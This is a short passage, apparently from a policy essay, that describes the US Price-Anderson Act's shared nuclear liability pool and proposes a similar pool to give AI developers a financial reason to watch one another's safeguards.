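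Nuclear power offers a precedent for covering losses that private insurers cannot cover alone. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each operator of a large reactor buys the private insurance available, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. Operators' liability stops at that limit, and Congress decides whether the public pays for the rest. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to watch one another's safeguards, although a handful of companies would have to fund it, and some of them have invested in their competitors.
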